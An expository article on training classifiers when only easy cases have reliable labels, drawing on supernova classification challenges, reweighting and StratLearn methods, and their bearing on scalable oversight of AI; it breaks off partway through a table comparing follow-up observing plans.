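# Supervising models when only the easy cases carry trustworthy labels

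## Why trustworthy labels exist only for the easy cases

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples whose correct answers, or labels, people already have, then applies it to examples whose answers nobody has. This works best when the two groups are alike. They often differ because people label the cases they can label cheaply and well, which tend to be the easy ones. Statisticians call this problem sample selection bias. Computer scientists treat it as part of domain adaptation, the study of how to adapt a model from one body of data to another.

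The problem is severe in both astronomy and AI oversight. Astronomers can identify the type of a bright exploding star almost beyond doubt, but they have no comparable test for the faint ones, which make up most of what their telescopes find. People who supervise AI systems can check a model's answer to a school arithmetic problem but often cannot check its answer to a research question. The problem is better documented in astronomy, where public data sets have let anyone test a remedy and count the errors since 2010.

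### How a spectrum identifies a supernova

A supernova is the explosion of a star. Astronomers sort supernovae into types mostly by their visible-light spectra near peak brightness (Gal-Yam, 2016, *Observational and Physical Classification of Supernovae*). A spectrum records how much light arrives at each wavelength. Each chemical element absorbs and emits light at its own wavelengths, so the spectrum shows what the exploding material contains.

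A supernova is spectroscopically confirmed when someone has taken its spectrum and identified its type from it. *Progenitors of core-collapse supernovae* (2009) summarizes the rules. A supernova with strong hydrogen lines is a Type II. One without hydrogen is a Type Ib if it shows helium, a Type Ia if it lacks helium but shows a characteristic silicon dip, and a Type Ic if it lacks both. The review *Type Ia Supernovae* places the dip near 6,100 ångströms, in the orange-red part of the spectrum, and notes that a Type Ib or Ic can look much like a Type Ia in its early days. Apart from that early ambiguity, the test is about as dependable as astronomical classification gets.

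Cosmologists want to pick out Type Ia supernovae because these explosions all have nearly the same intrinsic brightness. How bright one appears therefore shows how far away it is, and the distances trace how the universe has expanded. The other common types come from the collapse of massive stars and are much less uniform. Richards, Homrighausen and colleagues (2011) point out in *Semi-supervised Learning for Photometric Supernova Classification* that including other types in the sample can bias the cosmological estimates, while leaving out real Type Ia supernovae reduces their precision.

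### Why faint supernovae go without one

A spectrograph spreads an object's light over many narrow wavelength bins, and each bin must collect enough light to stand out from the noise. For faint objects this takes very long exposures. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, a scale on which larger numbers mean fainter objects and a difference of five means a factor of 100 in brightness. Richards and colleagues estimated how long a telescope with an 8-metre mirror would need to determine a supernova's type under average conditions: one minute at magnitude 20, 5 minutes at 22, 20 at 23, 100 at 24 and 600 at 25. A supernova at magnitude 25 is thus 100 times fainter than one at magnitude 20 but needs 600 times the exposure. In 400 hours of exposure, ignoring bad weather and the time spent pointing the telescope, an observatory could confirm 24,000 supernovae at magnitude 20 but only 40 at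 magnitude 25.

Newer telescopes have made the shortage worse because they find supernovae much faster than anyone can take spectra. The largest current search is the Legacy Survey of Space and Time (LSST) at the Rubin Observatory in Chile. Its alerts about objects that have changed began in February 2026 and should reach roughly 7 million a night in full operation, according to *The Via Project* (2026). *SPLASH* (2025) predicts that LSST will find over a million supernovae a year and that, with the observing resources available then, the share followed up with a spectrum would fall to about 1 in 500. New instruments that observe many objects at once could double or triple that share.

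One of these programmes, the 4MOST Time-Domain Extragalactic Survey (TiDES), will place an optical fibre on any supernova in the telescope's field of view that is still visible and brighter than magnitude 22.5, typically for a 45-minute exposure. For fainter supernovae, it will take a spectrum of the host galaxy only (*The La Silla Schmidt Southern Survey*, 2025). A galaxy's spectrum gives the distance but not the type of the explosion. TiDES should provide spectra for about 30,000 supernovae in all (*Forecast for growth-rate measurement using peculiar velocities from LSST supernovae*, 2025). For a second instrument, DESI, *The DESI Transients Survey* (2026) reports classifications of more than 250 supernovae and other transients down to about magnitude 22.5, and anticipates on the order of a thousand a year now that LSST is supplying targets. Mitra, Kessler and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully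 Photometric Approach to Type Ia Supernova Cosmology*, expect LSST to discover nearly a million Type Ia supernovae, the vast majority without a spectrum.

Astronomers have a light curve for each of these objects. A camera photographs the same patch of sky every few nights through several colour filters, and each photograph adds one brightness measurement to that filter's curve, which rises over days and fades over weeks or months. Light curves take little telescope time per object because one exposure covers everything in the field of view, and each filter lets through a wide band of wavelengths, so faint objects still register.

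Light curves are also indirect evidence of a supernova's type. Astronomers define the types by spectral features, so without a spectrum they have to infer the type from the shape and colour of the light curve, as *On the cosmological performance of photometrically classified supernovae with machine learning* (2019) notes. *Type Ia Supernovae* lists light-curve shape among the secondary criteria, none of which is sufficient by itself. The hardest task is separating Type Ia from Types Ib and Ic, which often have very similar light curves. Still, a program trained on enough confirmed examples can classify most supernovae correctly from their light curves, provided the examples resemble the objects it has to classify.

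### The 2010 classification challenge

By 2010 astronomers had published many methods for typing supernovae from light curves but had no common test for them. *Supernova Photometric Classification Challenge* (Kessler, Conley and colleagues, 2010) provided one. The organisers released a large batch of simulated light curves, gave the true types for a small subset, and invited anyone to classify the rest. They knew every type because the supernovae were simulated. One of their stated aims was to learn what sort of confirmed subset a classification program needs.

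In *Results from the Supernova Photometric Classification Challenge*, Kessler, Bassett and colleagues (2010) simulated supernovae as the Dark Energy Survey, then in preparation, would observe them, using its four filters and a year of recorded observing conditions from its site. They used two standard models for Type Ia. For the other types, they started from the light curves of 41 real supernovae with confirmed types, added four composite templates, and computed how each would look at other distances. Of about 101,000 simulated supernovae, they kept the roughly 18,000 whose light curves met some loose quality requirements.

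The confirmed subset held 1,256 objects, about 7% of the total. The organisers chose it by a rule meant to mimic real telescope practice. A 4-metre telescope could confirm objects down to magnitude 21.5 in the red r filter, and an 8-metre telescope could reach 23.5 in the near-infrared i filter. Within those limits the chance that an object received a spectrum was

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_0\,(1 - x^{\ell}), \qquad x = \frac{m_{\text{peak}} - M_{\min}}{m_{\lim} - M_{\min}},$$

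where $m_{\text{peak}}$ is the object's magnitude at its brightest, $m_{\lim}$ the faint limit, $M_{\min}$ the bright end of the range, and $\epsilon_0$ the highest possible chance. For the 8-metre telescope the range ran from 21.5 to 23.5, with $\ell = 6$ and $\epsilon_0 = 0.4$ for a Type Ia. A Type Ia that peaked at 22.5 thus had a 39% chance of confirmation through this route, one at 23.3 had a 19% chance, and one at 23.6 had none. The curve is almost flat for bright objects and drops steeply to zero at the limit.

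Under this rule, Type Ia supernovae made up 70% of the confirmed objects, which formed the training set, but only 26% of the unconfirmed ones. Most of the difference comes from brightness. Type Ia supernovae are brighter than most others, so at large distances nearly anything bright enough for a spectrum is a Type Ia. A programming error widened the gap by setting $\epsilon_0$ to 0.4 for Type Ia and 0.3 for everything else, which made a Type Ia a third more likely to be confirmed than another supernova of equal brightness. Correcting that error alone would lower the 70% to about 64%.

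To score the entries the organisers combined two quantities. Efficiency is the share of real Type Ia supernovae that a program finds, and purity is the share of the objects it calls Type Ia that really are. The figure of merit was

$$C = \frac{N_{\text{true}}}{N_{\text{total}}} \times \frac{N_{\text{true}}}{N_{\text{true}} + 3\,N_{\text{false}}},$$

where $N_{\text{total}}$ counts all the Type Ia supernovae in the data, $N_{\text{true}}$ those that the program labels correctly, and $N_{\text{false}}$ the other objects that it wrongly calls Type Ia. The first factor is the efficiency. The second would be the purity if the 3 were a 1. With the 3 in place, each false positive weighs as much in the denominator as three correct finds, and the score runs from 0 to a perfect 1.

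The penalty has a statistical basis. An astronomer counting Type Ia supernovae must estimate the number of false positives and subtract it. If the estimate comes from a confirmed subset that contains a fraction $f$ of all objects, its uncertainty corresponds to a penalty of $1 + 1/f$, which is about 15 for a 7% subset. Kessler and colleagues reasoned that other ways of estimating the contamination might do better, and they set the penalty at 3, a value they admit is arbitrary.

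With such a penalty, leaving objects unclassified can raise the score. The release note gives the example of a program that types half of the objects perfectly and can only guess at the rest, in a sample that is half Type Ia. If the program rejects the doubtful half, it finds 50% of the Type Ia supernovae with no false positives and scores 0.5. If it guesses, its efficiency rises to 75%, but it makes one false positive for every three correct finds, and a penalty of 3 lowers the score to 0.375.

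Ten groups submitted 22 entries by the 1 June deadline. Some groups fitted each light curve to a Type Ia model and kept the good fits. Others compared each light curve with templates of several types and chose the most probable type. Others trained statistical classifiers on the confirmed subset. A few plotted each object's distance against its redshift (the stretching of light by cosmic expansion, which increases with distance) and accepted those that lay where a Type Ia should. The best entries from the first three approaches did about equally well, and the last approach did somewhat worse for the nearest and farthest objects.

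Every entry scored markedly worse on the unconfirmed objects than on the confirmed ones. Depending on distance, the gap ranged from tens of percent to almost a factor of ten. The best entry on the unconfirmed objects, by the astronomer Masao Sako, had an average efficiency of 0.96 and an average purity of 0.79, meaning that it found nearly all the Type Ia supernovae, but about one in five of the objects it classified as Type Ia was something else. Those averages give a score of roughly 0.53 under the formula. This score may slightly overstate the method's performance, because six of Sako's eight templates for the other types came from supernovae that the organisers had also used to build the simulation, although Sako had chosen them independently.

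How much of the gap is due to faintness is unclear, because the figure of merit also depends on the mix of types. A program that calls every object Type Ia, which the organisers included as a reference, scores 0.44 on a sample that is 70% Type Ia and 0.10 on one that is 26% Type Ia, though it is no worse at telling supernovae apart on the second. A fall in efficiency is better evidence, since efficiency is measured only on the real Type Ia supernovae and does not depend on how many other objects are in the sample. Richards and colleagues, who had entered the challenge, found such a fall when they later reran their method on a corrected version of the data. Their program reached 95% purity and 87% efficiency on confirmed objects held back from training, but only 50% on both measures on the unconfirmed objects.

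Kessler and colleagues partly blamed the participants, who had generally treated the confirmed subset as a random sample of the whole. Newling, Varughese and colleagues, who had competed, concluded in *Statistical Classification Techniques for Photometric Supernova Typing* (2010) that their own methods need training data representative of the full population and would do poorly with the usual spectroscopic samples.

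### The reissued data

The challenge data had several faults besides the uneven confirmation rates. Some of the simulated Type Ia supernovae were about 0.2 magnitudes too bright on average, and the other types were slightly too dim, which may have made the two easier to separate. After the contest, the organisers corrected the known faults and released the simulation again with all the answers. The new version was harder for Richards and colleagues, whose method had scored 40% better on the old one.

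The reissued set contains 21,319 supernovae. Karpenka, Feroz and Hobson (2012), in *A simple and robust method for automated photometric classification of supernovae*, count 1,103 confirmed and 20,216 unconfirmed objects, while Autenrieth, van Dyk and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Learning*, count 1,102 confirmed. About 51% of the confirmed objects and 22% of the unconfirmed ones are Type Ia. The imbalance between types is milder than in 2010, but labels are scarcer, with 18 unconfirmed objects for every confirmed one, up from 13.

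Most later studies of the problem use this version, including *Optimising a magnitude-limited spectroscopic training sample for photometric classification of supernovae* (2020). Researchers have used this version to test methods for weighting the labelled objects, choosing better ones to observe, and creating artificial faint ones. Scores on it are not comparable with those from the original challenge, though some papers mistakenly attribute the 1,103 and 20,216 objects to that challenge.

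Lochner, McEwen and colleagues (2016), in *Photometric Supernova Classification With Machine Learning*, used the reissued data to test whether a better algorithm would make the bias harmless. They summarised the light curves in four ways, from a detailed physical model of Type Ia to a general-purpose signal decomposition, and passed each summary to five learning algorithms. They ran every combination twice, once with the biased confirmed set and once with 1,103 objects drawn at random. They scored each run by its AUC, the probability that a program ranks a random Type Ia above a random object of another type (0.5 is guesswork, 1 is perfect). Unlike the figure of merit, the AUC does not depend on the proportions of the types.

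With random training sets, the best combinations reached 0.98. With the biased set, every summary and every algorithm did significantly worse. The number of labels was the same in both cases, so the loss comes from which objects were labeled. Information about distance made up for the bias only with the physical model, which already relies on a large body of earlier supernova data.

### The same gap in the supervision of AI

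Developers shape the behaviour of language models largely with human judgments. People write example answers for the system to imitate, or they compare and grade the system's own answers, and training pushes the system towards what they approve. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a limit of this method. People can judge answers reliably on easy tasks but not on tasks beyond their expertise, and a system that comes to exceed human ability will work more and more on tasks of the second kind.

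Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Much of this research tries to strengthen the judge, for instance by having one AI system check another's work. Another hope is that hard tasks may need no labels because a model trained only on labels for easy cases may also perform well on hard ones, which is called easy-to-hard generalization. It differs from weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's unreliable labels for the hard cases and ends up outperforming that supervisor.

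Sun and colleagues studied this question using MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems that its makers had sorted into five levels of difficulty. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and trained on those problems together with their solutions. They treated levels 4 and 5 as hard, and for these the training data included only the questions. The hard problems do have solutions, and the researchers used the answers to score the results, much as the organisers of the supernova challenge knew the answers they held back.

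### Source, target and the ways they can differ

Autenrieth and colleagues set out a notation for the supernova case that fits both problems. In it, $x$ is what is known about every case and $y$ is the case's label. For a supernova, $x$ is the light curve and $y$ is the type. For an AI system, $x$ can be a question with a proposed answer, and $y$ whether the answer is correct. The source set contains the labelled cases $(x, y)$, and the target set contains cases for which only $x$ is available. The probability distributions governing the source and target sets are $p_S$ and $p_T$. Ordinary training would be enough if $p_S$ and $p_T$ were identical.

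**Covariate shift** means that the inputs differ while the rule linking input to label stays the same:

$$p_S(x) \neq p_T(x), \qquad p_S(y \mid x) = p_T(y \mid x).$$

Under covariate shift, the labelled set and the target set contain different proportions of each kind of case, but the labels remain valid guides. For example, bright supernovae are more common among the confirmed objects than among the rest, but two objects with identical light curves, including brightness, have the same chance of being a Type Ia whether or not somebody took a spectrum. Similarly, a labelled set might consist mostly of short algebra problems and the target set mostly of long proofs, with the same standard of correctness for both.

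**Label shift** means that the classes occur in different proportions:

$$p_S(y) \neq p_T(y).$$

In its strict form, label shift also assumes that each class looks the same in both sets, $p_S(x \mid y) = p_T(x \mid y)$. The 2010 programming error would have caused this kind of shift if it had acted alone, because it increased the share of Type Ia supernovae in the training set without changing how any type looks. Suppose an AI model answers 90% of easy questions correctly and 40% of hard ones. An evaluator trained on the easy answers will learn that most answers are right, and will then rate too many of the hard ones as correct.

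Unequal proportions alone do not show which of these shifts occurred, because a change in the inputs usually changes the proportions too. Autenrieth and colleagues treat the surplus of Type Ia in the confirmed set as a consequence of covariate shift. The two shifts need different corrections. Under strict label shift, unlike under covariate shift, the chance that a given light curve belongs to a Type Ia changes. If a curve fits Type Ia and Type Ic equally well, that chance is 50% when the two are equally common and 57% in a training set with four Type Ia for every three Type Ic.

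**Concept shift** means that the rule itself differs:

$$p_S(y \mid x) \neq p_T(y \mid x).$$

The same $x$ can point to different answers in the labelled and unlabelled sets simply because $x$ leaves something out. Richards and colleagues scaled every light curve to a common height so that their program would compare shapes and colours, not brightness. When Types Ia and Ic share a shape, most of the confirmed objects with that shape are Type Ia, because those are the ones bright enough for a spectrum, while a larger share of the unconfirmed ones are Type Ic. Autenrieth and colleagues included overall brightness and redshift among their inputs, which brings the same data much closer to covariate shift. An AI evaluator could go wrong in a similar way if it relied on how fluent and confident an answer is, since confident answers may nearly always be correct on easy questions but often wrong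 on hard ones.

**Overlap** is a condition on the source set, not a kind of shift. Every kind of case that occurs in the target set must have some chance of turning up in the source set. The propensity score $e(x)$ is the probability that a case with features $x$ belongs to the labelled set, and overlap requires

$$0 < e(x) < 1.$$

Only the lower bound matters. Cases with a score of 1 never occur in the target set, so the model does not need to handle them. A score of 0 means that the target set contains cases for which no labelled example can exist. In the 2010 challenge, this was true of any supernova that stayed fainter than both spectroscopic limits. In the MATH experiment, it is true of every problem at levels 4 and 5, if difficulty level counts as part of $x$.

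## Correcting the bias by reweighting or stratifying the labelled cases

One way to handle an unrepresentative labelled set is to treat it as a biased sample and correct for the bias. When too few young people answer a survey, pollsters give each young respondent more weight. This approach needs no new labels, and it is most convincing when people understand why some cases have labels and others do not. For example, astronomers can measure the brightness of every object, confirmed or not, so they can work out how over-represented each kind of object is among the confirmed ones and adjust for it.

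### The reweighting identity

A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how bad the prediction $f(x)$ is when the true label is $y$. Training normally minimises the average loss over the source set. The average that matters is the one over the target set, which nobody can compute directly because the target labels are missing. It can be rewritten as an average over the source set:

$$\mathbb{E}_T[\ell] = \iint \ell\; p_T(y \mid x)\, p_T(x)\, dy\, dx = \iint \ell\; p_S(y \mid x)\, \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\, p_S(x)\, dy\, dx = \mathbb{E}_S[\,w(x)\,\ell\,],$$

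where $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ is the importance weight, which says how much more common a kind of case is in the target set than in the source set. The middle step relies on two assumptions: covariate shift, which allows $p_S(y \mid x)$ to replace $p_T(y \mid x)$, and overlap, which ensures that $p_S(x)$ is not zero for any target case. The weight itself depends only on $x$, which is available for every case.

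Suppose that bright objects make up 80% of the labelled set and 20% of the target set, and that a classifier misclassifies 5% of bright objects and 30% of faint ones. Its error rate on the labelled set is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. Reweighting gives each bright object a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each faint one a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the reweighted error rate is 0.8 × 0.25 × 5% + 0.2 × 4 × 30% = 25%. This is the error rate on the target set, and calculating it requires no target labels.

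Weights can also change which classifier looks best. A second classifier that misclassifies 12% of bright objects and 20% of faint ones has an error rate of 13.6% on the labelled set, worse than the first one's 10%. On the target set, its error rate is 18.4%, better than the first one's 25%. Training with weights favours the second classifier, because a mistake on a faint object counts 16 times as much as a mistake on a bright one.

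In practice the weights have to be estimated. One way is to pool the labelled and unlabelled cases and train a separate classifier to predict which set each case came from. Its output is an estimate of the propensity score $e(x)$, and Autenrieth and colleagues give the conversion

$$w(x) \approx \frac{n_S}{n_T}\left(\frac{1}{e(x)} - 1\right),$$

where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of source and target cases. With 1,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled objects in the example above, the score is 800/2,800 = 0.286 for a bright object and 200/8,200 = 0.024 for a faint one, and the formula returns the weights 0.25 and 4.

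The formula also makes the method sensitive to small errors in the estimated scores of faint objects. If the estimated score is too low by 0.012, a bright object's weight rises by about 6%, but a faint object's weight doubles. A few labelled objects with large, badly estimated weights can then dominate the result, as if the labelled set were much smaller.

### Nearest-neighbour weights for galaxies

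Astronomers were using weights of this kind by 2008 for a related problem. Only a spectrum gives a galaxy's redshift precisely, and most galaxies in a survey have no spectrum. Lima, Cunha and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Redshift Distribution of Faint Galaxy Samples*, set out to recover the distribution of redshifts across a whole survey from the minority of galaxies that have one. Their method has four steps:

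1. Treat each galaxy's magnitudes in the survey's filters as coordinates, so that similar galaxies lie close together.
2. For each labelled galaxy, find a fixed number of its nearest labelled neighbours, such as 16, and note the distance to the farthest of them.
3. Count the unlabelled galaxies within that distance.
4. Divide the number of unlabelled galaxies by the number of labelled ones. Up to a constant factor, this is $w(x)$.

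Adding up the weights of the labelled galaxies in each redshift range then gives an estimate of the survey's redshift distribution. Fixing the number of labelled neighbours makes the region small where labelled galaxies are plentiful and large where they are scarce, so calculating a weight never involves dividing by zero. Using 16 neighbours gives each weight a random error of at least 25%, but using many more makes the region include galaxies that are not much alike.

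Lima and colleagues tested the method on 500,000 simulated galaxies, using 100,000 labelled ones that were mostly brighter but extended to the same faint limit. They compared the estimated and true redshift distributions using a chi-squared statistic, where zero is a perfect match. Weighting scored 0.001, compared with 0.023 for a neural network that estimated each galaxy's redshift separately. The network did worse because its errors on individual galaxies produced false peaks in the distribution.

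A test on real galaxies was less clear-cut. The target set was a survey of 2,078 galaxies, and the labelled set combined 286,378 galaxies from other surveys. One round of weighting scored 0.29, slightly worse than the neural network's 0.25. The score improved to 0.10 after the team repeatedly discarded labelled galaxies with zero weight and recalculated the weights of the rest. However, they designed this procedure after seeing where the first estimates missed the true redshifts, which would be impossible if the target labels were unknown.

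The method works with a very uneven labelled set as long as that set covers the whole range of the target set, at least sparsely. *Photometric Redshift Probability Distributions for Galaxies in the SDSS DR8* (2011), which applied these weights to a large sky survey, describes the estimate as nearly unbiased provided that the labelled and unlabelled samples differ in selection only through the quantities used to compute the weights. If astronomers fail to get redshifts for a particular type of galaxy, and that type cannot be identified from the magnitudes, some bias remains after weighting.

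Getting a distribution right is also easier than getting each galaxy right. The follow-up paper *Estimating the Redshift Distribution of Photometric Galaxy Samples II* (2008) estimates a range of likely redshifts for a single galaxy from its 100 nearest labelled neighbours. One galaxy in its tests had a true redshift of 0.56, far from the most likely value for galaxies that looked like it. Weights can correct a sample's proportions but cannot add information missing from the magnitudes.

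### StratLearn

Autenrieth and colleagues avoid the unstable division by using propensity scores only to sort the cases. The idea comes from medical statistics, where researchers compare treated and untreated patients who had the same chance of receiving the treatment. Their method, StratLearn, replaces the treatment with the label. On the reissued supernova challenge data, it worked as follows:

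1. The researchers described each supernova by 102 numbers: 100 that capture how its light curve resembles the others, plus its redshift and overall brightness.
2. They pooled the confirmed and unconfirmed supernovae and fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to estimate each one's chance of being in the confirmed set.
3. They ranked all the supernovae by this score and cut the ranking into five equal groups, called strata.
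4. Within a stratum, they trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on the confirmed supernovae and used it to classify the unconfirmed ones.

The justification is a proposition about cases with the same score. If covariate shift holds and $0 < e(x) < 1$, then

$$p_T(x, y \mid e(x)) = p_S(x, y \mid e(x)).$$

Supernovae with a score of 0.1 may differ in many ways, but each had a one-in-ten chance of being confirmed, so the confirmed ones are a random tenth of the group. The inputs $x$ therefore have the same distribution among the confirmed and the unconfirmed. This is the balancing property of the propensity score, which Rosenbaum and Rubin proved in 1983. Under covariate shift, inputs and labels together also have the same distribution in both. Within the group, the confirmed supernovae are then a fair sample, and ordinary training is enough.

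No data set has enough cases with exactly the same score, so StratLearn groups cases with similar scores, and the match within each stratum is approximate. Autenrieth and colleagues chose five strata because the statistician William Cochran had shown in 1968 that five groups remove at least 90% of the bias for many distributions. Users can also check the match in $x$, since the check requires no labels.

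The researchers measured performance on the unconfirmed supernovae by AUC:

| Training data and correction | AUC |
|---|---|
| Confirmed supernovae, no correction | 0.902 |
| Confirmed supernovae, best result in the main comparison of weighting methods | 0.923 |
| Confirmed supernovae, StratLearn | 0.958 |
| Representative sample of the same size | 0.972 |

Weighting closed 30% of the performance gap between the biased and the representative training sets, and StratLearn closed 80%. The 0.923 came from nearest-neighbour weights, which determined how often each confirmed supernova entered the random forest's training samples. Also using weights to choose the forest's settings gave 0.924 with a different weight estimate. Using weights only to choose the settings gave results as low as 0.897, below the uncorrected result. On the original 2010 data, which are easier to classify, StratLearn again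 beat the best weighting, by 0.977 to 0.942, and a representative training set reached 0.981.

The proposition explains only part of StratLearn's success. Three of the five strata contained too few confirmed supernovae to train a classifier, so the researchers pooled the few they had with the confirmed supernovae from the second stratum. Most of the training data for the unconfirmed supernovae in those three strata therefore came from supernovae with higher scores, and the proposition doesn't guarantee that this works. The evidence that it worked well is empirical and comes from simulated supernovae.

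Autenrieth and colleagues attribute StratLearn's advantage over weighting to unstable weights, a problem that gets worse as the number of features grows. A second experiment supports this explanation. They estimated galaxy redshifts from five real features, then added 10 and later 50 columns of random numbers, and StratLearn's lead over the weighting methods grew.

StratLearn's lead over weighting methods can disappear when there are few features. In one test, the researchers trained a linear model on white wines to predict the quality scores of red wines from 11 chemical measurements. In another, they used data on younger Parkinson's patients to predict the severity of symptoms in older ones. StratLearn reduced the mean squared error from 1.024 to 0.715 on the wines and from 130.9 to 115.0 on the patients, but one weighting method did slightly better. Both corrections helped even though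 the researchers had withheld the wine's colour and the patient's age, which meant that the covariate shift assumption did not strictly hold.

### StratLearn on galaxy redshifts

In *StratLearn-z*, Moretti, Autenrieth and colleagues (2024) examined what happens as the bias increases. They divided 100,000 simulated galaxies into labelled and target sets in four ways, from a random split to one in which the labelled galaxies were much brighter. Each labelled set had 20,000 galaxies and each target set about 63,000, and they repeated every split 15 times. They compared StratLearn with GPz, an established program for estimating redshifts that makes no such correction for the bias.

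StratLearn's root-mean-square error grew by 40%, from 0.058 with a random split to 0.082 under the strongest bias. GPz's grew by 81%, from 0.084 to 0.153. Under the strongest bias, the average offset from the true redshift was 0.005 for StratLearn and 0.038 for GPz.

The growth in error is better evidence about stratification than the final scores are, because StratLearn was already ahead with a random split, where there was no bias to correct. Part of its lead therefore comes from the underlying estimators. GPz did better on one measure, the median quality of the predicted range of redshifts, because it gave tighter ranges for the many nearby galaxies. The study includes no weighting method, so it does not show whether stratification or weighting is the better correction. The conditions were also favourable, since selection depended only on brightness in one filter and that brightness was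 among the features. Moretti and colleagues acknowledge that selection in real surveys can depend on other things, such as galaxy type.

### Do weights affect large neural networks?

These experiments used random forests, linear models and other fairly small models. Modern AI systems are neural networks that often have enough parameters to fit every training example, and reweighting the examples can lose its effect on such models.

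Weights matter when a model cannot fit all its training data. A straight line cannot follow a curve everywhere, so the weights determine where it fits well. A network that classifies every training example correctly faces no such trade-off. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After enough passes through the training data, this effect disappeared for most of the weights. Networks trained with different weights then made the same predictions about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

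The explanation involves cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. Let $z$ be an example's margin, which measures how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary between classes. When $z$ is large, the loss is approximately $e^{-z}$, and a weight $w$ changes it to

$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \ln w)}.$$

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by $\ln 256 \approx 5.5$. Once the network classifies everything correctly, further training keeps increasing the margins, so this fixed reduction matters less and less. For a linear classifier, the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class, whatever the weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed the formal theory of this effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

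Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replied that the problem lies in the loss and not in the size of the network. They used a loss that falls off as $1/z^{\alpha}$ for large margins. Since

$$\frac{w}{z^{\alpha}} = \frac{1}{(z/w^{1/\alpha})^{\alpha}},$$

a weight now divides the margin by a constant factor, and this still matters when the margins are large. The researchers trained networks on photographs of cats and dogs with ten cats for every dog, and on photographs of celebrities with some groups under-represented. With weights, the new loss beat cross-entropy by as much as 9% in test accuracy.

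Wang and colleagues got their best results with weights more extreme than the identity gives. In a simple case they analysed mathematically, the right weight was the cube of the usual one, and in their experiments they raised the usual weights to the power 1.5 or 2. So the weights that give an unbiased estimate of the target loss may not train the best classifier.

Simpler methods can preserve the effect of weighting. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of it, but dropout, another common safeguard against overfitting, did not. Discarding examples from the over-represented class also changed the networks' predictions where weighting had failed to. Stratification resembles discarding because each model trains on only part of the labelled set. It should therefore keep working in large networks, but Autenrieth and colleagues did not test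 it on one.

Stopping training early also helps, which may matter most for language models. Byrd and Lipton repeated their experiment with BERT, an early language model, training it to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. The effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, while developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that weights can still influence how well a network generalizes when training time is limited.

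This dispute bears only indirectly on easy and hard cases. Byrd and Lipton gave every example of a class the same weight, which is a correction for label shift, whereas covariate shift calls for weights that vary with the input. The dispute also concerns only training. Someone can still use weights to estimate a finished model's error rate, as in the example of bright and faint objects, however large the model is.

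### Weighting in the training of language models

The closest recent application to language models concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. As the language model learns, its answers become less like the ones people compared, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this as covariate shift. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had examined whether methods for adapting to distribution shift could help.

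Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current language model would be likely to produce. For a question $s$ and two answers $a_1$ and $a_2$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_1 \mid s)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(a_2 \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_1 \mid s)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a_2 \mid s)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities that the original and current language models assign to an answer. Astronomers have to estimate their weights, but these can be computed exactly, because a language model assigns a probability to any text.

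Ackermann and colleagues tested the method mainly on summarization, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. With a one-billion-parameter language model, standard training produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, averaged over three runs. The new method raised this to 73.6%.

Much of that gain may come from a change to the training penalty rather than from the weights. The penalty keeps the language model close to an earlier version of itself, and the method updates which version that is. In a separate comparison with one run per method, standard training won 59.6% of the time, the new penalty alone 67.5%, and the full method 68.6% or 71.7%, depending on the number of rounds. Retraining the reward model therefore added about 1 to 4 percentage points, while results for the same method varied by 2 or 3 points between runs. The weights were also nearly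 uniform, because the researchers raised them to the power 0.001 to keep them stable. This turns a ratio of a million to one into 1.014 to one.

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, address preferences that vary between regions and groups of users by training the language model to do well under the worst case within a set of possible shifts. They therefore do not need to estimate weights for one particular target. They report substantially better results than standard training when preferences shift.

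Ackermann and colleagues correct for a change in the answers, and Xu, Vemuri and colleagues correct for a change in people's preferences. Neither study uses labels on easy questions to prepare a model for hard ones. To correct for a shift from easy to hard questions, developers would have to estimate the weights from features of the questions, such as topic and length, because they would have no exact formula. They would also need labels for at least a few hard questions, which the training data in Sun and colleagues' MATH experiment lacked.

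## Spending a small labelling budget on chosen hard cases

Weighting and stratification make better use of existing labels, but they cannot make up for regions that have none. Richards, Starr and colleagues (2011), in *Active Learning to Overcome Sample Selection Bias*, recommend getting some labels from those regions. Such labels are expensive, so it matters how few are enough and who can supply them.

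### Fewer spectra of fainter supernovae

In their supernova study, Richards and colleagues compared several ways of using 400 hours on an 8-metre telescope, roughly the exposure time it would have taken to observe the confirmed set in the reissued challenge data. One plan observed the brightest supernovae first. Others drew at random from all supernovae brighter than some limit until the time ran out. They trained their program on each set and scored it on the unconfirmed supernovae, using the challenge's figure of merit.

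| Follow-up plan | Supernovae observed | Purity | Efficiency | Figure of merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightest first | 2,451 | 24% | 13% | 0.011 |
| The challenge's confirmed set | 1,103 | 50% | 50% | 0.126 |
| Random, to magnitude 23.5 | 1,273 | 40% | 32% | 0.058 |
| Random, to magnitude 24 | 587 | 61% | 46% | 0.155 |
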